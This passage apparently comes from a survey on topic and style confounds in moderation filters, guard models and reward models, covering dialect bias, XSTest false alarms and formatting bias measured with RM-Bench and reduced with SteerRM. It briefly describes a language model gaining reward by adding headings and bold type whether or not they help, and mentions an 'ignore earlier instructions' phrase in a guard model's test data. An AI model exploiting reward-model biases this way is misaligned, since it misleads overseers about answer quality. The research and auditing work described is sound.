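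The method is also weak at capturing habits that extend over a whole text. It keeps only a feature's strongest activation, so a feature for "thorough" has about the same value whether the word occurs once or ten times. However, the feature for frequent use of "the" suggests that the language model's activations can sometimes encode a word's frequency before they reach the SAE. A style code computed from the whole text is better suited to such habits, provided that it is trained to capture them.

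### Comparisons with VAE codes

None of these studies compares SAE features with a VAE's topic and style codes on the same classifier. EAVAE's style code also detects AI text, but it was tested on different data, so the results aren't comparable. The closest comparison, by Girrbach and Akata, covers only topic. They report that topics built from SAE features were more coherent than those from strong alternatives, including VAE-based topic models. Coherence measures how well a topic's words belong together, so it doesn't show whether the topic is free of style.

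Combining the two methods is difficult. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, added a VAE's random noise to an SAE that keeps the 256 largest of its 2,048 features. The values near the cut-off are so close together that the noise changes which features are selected. When the model processed the same token twice, only about 50 of the 256 selected features matched, compared with the 32 expected by chance. The share of variation that the model could reconstruct fell from 90% to 33%, almost entirely because of the noise rather than the KL penalty. Baker and Li also mention another hybrid, VAEase, whose developers report sparser codes than an SAE or a VAE of the same capacity.

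## What have audits of moderation filters and reward models found?

A moderation filter decides whether a text is abusive or unsafe, and a reward model scores a language model's answers. Audits have found filters that flag harmless texts because of their subject or the writer's dialect, and reward models that score wrong answers above right ones because the wrong ones are better formatted. Most of these audits compared groups of texts, removed words, or changed one property of a text and scored it again, rather than using separate topic and style codes.

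### Flagging a topic

Abuse is rare on social media, so a random sample of posts contains too little of it to train a filter. Many researchers have therefore searched for posts on subjects that tend to attract abuse. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed that this can make the abuse label correlate with the subject. Its main example is a widely used collection of 16,165 tweets gathered with 17 search terms. Many of the tweets discuss whether women are suited to be football commentators, and these often contain sexist remarks.

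Wiegand and colleagues measured each word's association with abuse by its pointwise mutual information,

PMI = log [p(abusive | word) / p(abusive)].

In this collection, 35.3% of the tweets are abusive. A word equally common in abusive and harmless tweets has a PMI of 0, and a word that occurs only in abusive tweets has the maximum PMI, log(1/0.353) = 1.04. The ten highest-scoring words included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In another collection of tweets, sampled nearly at random, the top ten were all insults and swear words.

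They then trained a simple classifier on the football-heavy collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mention football or sport. It flagged 350 of them (70%), but at most 5% of the 500 were abusive, so at least 325 of the flagged tweets were harmless. The classifier's macro-F1 of 80.5 in an ordinary test did not reveal this problem. Removing 25 topical words from the data lowered the score to 74.7. This modest drop probably understates the reliance on topic, because the 25 words came from the top 100 and other topical words remained.

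Authorship is a second confound in the collection. Two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could appear to detect racism when it had only learned to recognise that account's writing style or favourite subjects.

A classifier trained on these tweets scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on five other collections. For two of the collections closest to random sampling, training a classifier on one and testing it on the other gave scores of about 85. The collections also come from different websites and follow different labelling rules, so the choice of search terms may not explain the whole gap.

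### Flagging a dialect

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reported a style-related failure involving African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. Dialect counts as style here because a writer can make the same statement in AAE or in another variety of English.

Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model based on tweet locations and US census data. In two collections that researchers often use to train filters, tweets more likely to be in African American English (AAE) were also more likely to be labelled offensive (a correlation of 0.42) or abusive (0.35). The team then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on AAE and on "White-aligned" English. The false-flag rate is the share of tweets without a label that the classifier wrongly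 gave that label.

| Collection and label | False flags, AAE | False flags, White-aligned | Accuracy, AAE | Accuracy, White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets, "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 100,000 tweets, "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on AAE than on White-aligned English, even though it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets. This could happen if annotators labelled most of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, since a classifier that flags nearly all of them would usually agree with the annotators. An auditor who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the filter favoured AAE.

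The groups of tweets in these comparisons could also differ in topic, because their content isn't held fixed. A pair of sentences in the same paper comes closer to isolating style. Perspective, a toxicity tool from Google's parent company Alphabet, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the two mean the same in AAE. With a cut-off of 50%, changing only the style changes the label, which meets half of the definition of a style-driven decision.

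The labels may also be wrong. Sap and colleagues asked people whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, scoring no as 0, maybe as 0.5 and yes as 1. AAE tweets averaged 0.55 under ordinary instructions and 0.44 when the instructions mentioned the tweet's dialect. If annotators who don't think about dialect overrate offensiveness, some of the classifier's flags that were counted as correct are also errors, and the true rate of false flags is higher than 46.3%.

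In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to make a hate-speech classifier rely less on signs of African American English (AAE). Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed that such training can leave information about dialect in a classifier's representations, so an auditor should still rewrite texts in another dialect and check whether the labels change.

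### More recent systems

Larger and commercial systems show problems similar to those of the small classifiers from 2019. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes an audit of five commercial moderation services that used more than five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They flagged too many posts that argue against hate or use reclaimed slurs, and missed too much hate expressed in coded language without such words. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

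We would expect this pattern of errors from a filter that detects which group a post is about and treats that as evidence of hate. CATCH, the cross-platform hate-speech model, was designed to avoid this by keeping information about the target group out of the representation it uses to classify posts.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test in which six open-weight language models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, labelled the sentiment of texts in African American English and of standard English versions of the same texts. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of pairs. Converting a text to standard English can change its meaning slightly, so the audit used a measure designed to separate this effect from the model's own bias. Grammatical features triggered the bias most strongly, so removing a list of dialect words would probably not be enough to prevent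 it. Sentiment labelling is a different task from moderation, but a filter built on one of these models could have the same bias.

### Safe prompts with alarming words

Many filters now check the prompts people send to a language model. These filters are often language models themselves, known as guard models. XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, measures how often they flag harmless requests that contain alarming words. It has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. One safe prompt is "How can I not bomb the test at school?", where "bomb" means to fail.

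A filter that flags this prompt has treated a single word as evidence of a topic the prompt isn't about. The benchmark therefore tests whether a filter can identify the topic from the entire sentence, rather than testing topic or style as a whole.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a false-positive rate on XSTest of 4.00% for its guard model, LR-GUARD, and 4.80% for ARBITER, the earlier model LR-GUARD learned from. ARBITER writes out the most plausible safe and unsafe readings of a prompt and then compares them. LR-GUARD makes the same comparison in its internal activations without writing it out.

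The paper gives false-positive rates only for these two models, but we can work out the others from their precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe prompts that are flagged). LlamaGuard3-8B, for example, has a recall of 80.0%, so it flagged 160 of the 200 unsafe prompts. Its precision is 95.2%, so it flagged 160/0.952 = 168 prompts in total, of which 8 were safe.

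| Guard model | Safe prompts flagged, of 250 | Unsafe prompts missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 8 | 40 |
| RLShield (Llama-3.1-8B) | 9 | 18 |
| LR-GUARD | 10 | 9 |
| ARBITER | 12 | 6 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 17 | 45 |
| GradSafe | 24 | 13 |
| RLShield (Llama-2-7B) | 29 | 7 |

LR-GUARD flagged two fewer safe prompts than ARBITER but missed three more unsafe ones, and the benchmark is too small to rank them on those differences. LlamaGuard3-8B flagged the fewest safe prompts but missed a fifth of the unsafe ones. A filter can have a low false-positive rate because it uses context to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones or because it flags fewer prompts overall, so its false-positive and false-negative rates should be read together.

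A model that does well on XSTest can still raise many false alarms on other benchmarks. The same version of LR-GUARD flagged 40.11% of the safe prompts in AEGIS2.0, another safety benchmark, while a version trained on AEGIS2.0's training data flagged 16.46%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The difference suggests that many of the errors occur because the datasets define unsafe content differently, which XSTest can't detect because it tests only how models respond to alarming words.

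### What sets off a false alarm

Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, inspected some of their guard model's errors by hand. GLiGuard is small, with 0.3 billion parameters, and predicts several labels at once, including whether a text is safe and which of 14 kinds of harm it involves. Its false alarms included:

- figurative language, such as a remark about having to "burn it down" to avoid a financial setback
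- sensitive subjects, such as a question about whether to ask someone out on a date, which it classed as sexual content
- very short texts, such as "Like a gun?"
- a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, followed by a harmless request about marketing.

The question about a date is the clearest topical error, because the model treated mentioning a subject as harmful. The stock phrase is closer to a stylistic cue, since it has little to do with what the user wants. But without changing the prompts, we can't tell how many of the errors are topic-driven.

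One of GLiGuard's rules may make it more likely to flag harmless texts because of their topic. The model flags a text if it predicts any kind of harm, even when its main safety label is "safe". The kinds of harm are mostly topics, such as violence or sexual content, so a text's topic can be enough to trigger a flag. The rule raised the F1 score from 95.8 to 99.0 on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark.

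GLiGuard also did poorly on a version of XSTest in which models classify answers instead of prompts. Its F1 was 74.3, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard, the best of the seven models tested. GLiGuard still had the second-highest average over four such benchmarks (82.7), so an average can hide a serious weakness on harmless texts that resemble harmful ones.

Some of GLiGuard's apparent false positives may be labeling errors in the benchmarks. One prompt labeled "safe" asks for help finding a hit man, and another asks what a fatal dose is. Zaratiana and colleagues argue that GLiGuard's true false-positive rate is lower than its scores suggest. This is plausible, but they don't report how many labels they disputed, and they were judging their own model.

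### How reward models learn style

To improve a language model's answers, developers train it to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and computes a score r(x, y). Developers first train the reward model on pairs of answers for which people have chosen the one they prefer. The first answer's score minus the second's is the logit of the predicted probability that people prefer the first, and training raises the predicted probability of the choices people made. If two answers score 2 and 1, for example, the logit is 1 and the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 73%.

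Suppose people choose the better-formatted of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference scores the better-formatted answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. During training, the language model can get this bonus on every answer by adding headings and bold type, whether or not they help the reader, so a mild human preference can lead the model to add them routinely.

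Earlier studies have found that reward models favour superficial properties such as length, wordiness, politeness and formatting, according to *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were also on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language, another name for AAE.

Sun and colleagues measured the effect of formatting with RM-Bench, a benchmark that has a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each written in several styles. The correct answer is better formatted in the Easy comparisons, both answers have the same format in the Normal ones, and the incorrect answer is better formatted in the Hard ones. This is a crossed test, like the earlier one with swapped fandoms. A reward model that ignored format would score the same on Easy and Hard.

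Sun and colleagues tested six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 88.1% accuracy on Easy comparisons, 74.2% on Normal and 46.2% on Hard. The Easy and Hard comparisons use the same answers in different formats, so the format must change which answer the models prefer in at least 42% of cases. One model, Tulu, fell from 91.9% on Easy to 33.9% on Hard, so it usually preferred the wrong answer on the Hard comparisons.

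### A separate head for length

ODIN, a 2024 method, splits the reward between two small output layers, or heads, that share the same internal representation. Training encourages one head's score to correlate with the answer's length and the other's not to. Training also fits the sum of the two scores to people's preferences. Developers then discard the length head and use only the other score to train a language model.

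The length head captures people's preference for long answers separately from the score that developers keep. But as with LEACE, removing the correlation between that score and length can leave a nonlinear relation, such as higher scores for medium-length answers.

Decorrelating a score from length also limits how well it can measure quality when longer answers really are better, for instance because they are more complete. If the correlation between true quality and length is 0.5, a score uncorrelated with length can account for at most 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the variance in quality.

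### An information bottleneck

InfoRM, also from 2024, limits how much information about an answer can reach the reward. An encoder turns the prompt and answer into a probability distribution over codes, as in a VAE, but the model computes a score from the code instead of rebuilding the text. An information bottleneck of this kind maximises

I(z;y) − β I(z;x),

where *z* is the code, *x* is the text and *y* is the human preference. The first term rewards information that helps predict the preference, and the second penalises all information about the text. As in a VAE, neither can be computed exactly, so a variational bottleneck minimises

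−log P(the observed preference) + β(KL₁ + KL₂)

instead. KL₁ and KL₂ are the KL divergences of the two answers' codes from the prior.

This objective has no term for length or format. A cue stays in the code if it lowers the average loss by more than β times the information needed to store it. In the example where people choose the better-formatted answer 60% of the time, knowing the format lowers the average loss by only 0.02 nats. With β = 0.1, format is worth storing only if it adds less than 0.2 nats to the KL terms. If people chose the better-formatted answer 80% of the time, the loss would fall by 0.19 nats, and this limit would rise to 1.9 nats.

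A bottleneck can remove weak stylistic preferences and irrelevant details but keep the strongest biases, because those biases predict the training labels well. To remove a strong bias, developers need different preference data or a loss that explicitly targets the unwanted cue, as ODIN's does.

### Suppressing format features

Sun and colleagues' method, SteerRM, changes an existing reward model without retraining it. It uses public sparse autoencoders for the reward model's base language model. To find the features that respond to format, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, which marks headings with hash signs and bold type with asterisks. GPT-4.1 mini then removed the markup without changing the words.

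For each feature, they calculated how much its average activation differs between the two versions, and how much this difference varies between answers. After rescaling both quantities to between 0 and 1, they scored the feature by

average difference / (variability + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with an average difference of 0.5 and a variability of 0.1 scores about 5, while one with 0.8 and 0.4 scores only about 2. The formula thus favours features that respond to markup consistently. SteerRM sets the ten highest-scoring features to zero, rebuilds the activations from the remaining features, and lets the reward model continue from there.

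As a comparison, Sun and colleagues tried subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations directly, without a sparse autoencoder. These are the averages over the six reward models:

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Average difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

After direct subtraction, the models' accuracy on Normal comparisons was close to chance. Sun and colleagues attribute this to information about quality mixed into the difference. Two of the models scored about 20% on Easy and 81% on Hard, so they seem to have developed a strong preference for plain text.

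SteerRM raised accuracy on Hard by 7.3 points but lowered it by 5.1 points on Easy and about one point on Normal. Format still affected the models' scores. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41.9 points to 29.5, so about 70% of it remained. The remaining gap could come from other formatting features or from properties such as length, which Sun and colleagues didn't use to choose the features.

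The size of the benefit is also slightly uncertain because rebuilding the activations changes the scores even when no feature is suppressed. Rebuilding alone moved the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average in the layers used. The main results don't include a comparison with rebuilt activations and every feature intact, so they don't show how much of the change comes from suppressing format.

Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment on a reward model based on Gemma and found a similar gain on Hard (5.7 points) and loss on Easy (4.3 points). They also tested politeness by adding phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 pairs. This lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The increase is only ten pairs, so it is only weak evidence that the method works for other kinds of style.

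Automatic descriptions of features were unreliable here too. Another language model had described one of the format features as being about data structures and functions in programming, but the feature activated most strongly on the markers for bold and italic type. An auditor who trusted the description would have classified a formatting cue as topical.

Suppressing features chosen for a different reward model was riskier. When Sun and colleagues did this to Tulu, its accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on Normal fell from 73.8% to 63.4%. Both answers in a Normal comparison have the same format, so the loss there can't come from removing an unfair formatting advantage. They suggest that Tulu may use these features to judge clarity or structure.

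### When style is legitimate evidence

If Tulu uses format to assess clarity, removing every effect of format makes its assessments less accurate. A numbered list can make a recipe easier to follow, and a user who asks for a table should get one, so people who prefer such answers aren't necessarily making a mistake.

Suppose a reward model scores answers as quality + 0.8 × layout, where layout is 1 for a clearly laid-out answer and 0 for a plain one, but readers would give layout a weight of only 0.3. The model scores a well-laid-out answer with a quality of 0.5 above a plain one with a quality of 1.0 (1.3 to 1.0), while readers would prefer the plain one (1.0 to 0.8). Setting the layout weight to zero corrects this error but creates another. Readers would prefer a well-laid-out answer with a quality of 0.9 to the same plain one (1.2 to 1.0), but the model would now score the plain one higher.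 Any weight between 0.1 and 0.5, including the readers' 0.3, gets both comparisons right.

Topic and style codes or sparse features can show that the weight on formatting is 0.8, but not that it should be 0.3. To find the right weight, developers could show people the same answer with and without formatting and ask which is more useful. They could then reduce the effect of formatting to match their answers, instead of removing it.

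Whether suppression helps also depends on how often format is misleading. If we ignore the Normal comparisons, SteerRM's average results imply that the gain on Hard outweighs the loss on Easy only if more than 41% of the comparisons are Hard. Among ordinary answers, the correct one may usually be better formatted, so the share of Hard comparisons could be lower than that. But once a language model learns to format every answer well, format no longer indicates quality, and a reward model that relies on it will make more mistakes.

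In moderation, too, a style-driven decision can be correct. "Nice house. It would be a shame if anything happened to it" is about a house, and the threat lies in how the writer says it. A filter meant to catch threats would miss this one if it ignored tone.

In Sap and colleagues' data, African American English (AAE) was clearly correlated with the label "offensive", so a filter could gain accuracy by using dialect. But it would then be repeating the judgements of annotators who found the tweets less offensive once they considered the dialect. Sap and colleagues conclude that "text alone does not determine offensiveness", since the same words can be friendly from one speaker and insulting from another. In such cases, even perfect representations of topic and style would lack information needed for the decision.

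An auditor needs a standard for which cues a classifier may use, and can't derive it from predictive accuracy. The standard might let a moderation filter rely on threats and insults, but not on dialect or the mere mention of a group. It might let a reward model favor formatting that the user asked for, but not length for its own sake. If the auditor lists the acceptable cues before looking at the results, it is harder to excuse a cue just because the classifier depends on it.
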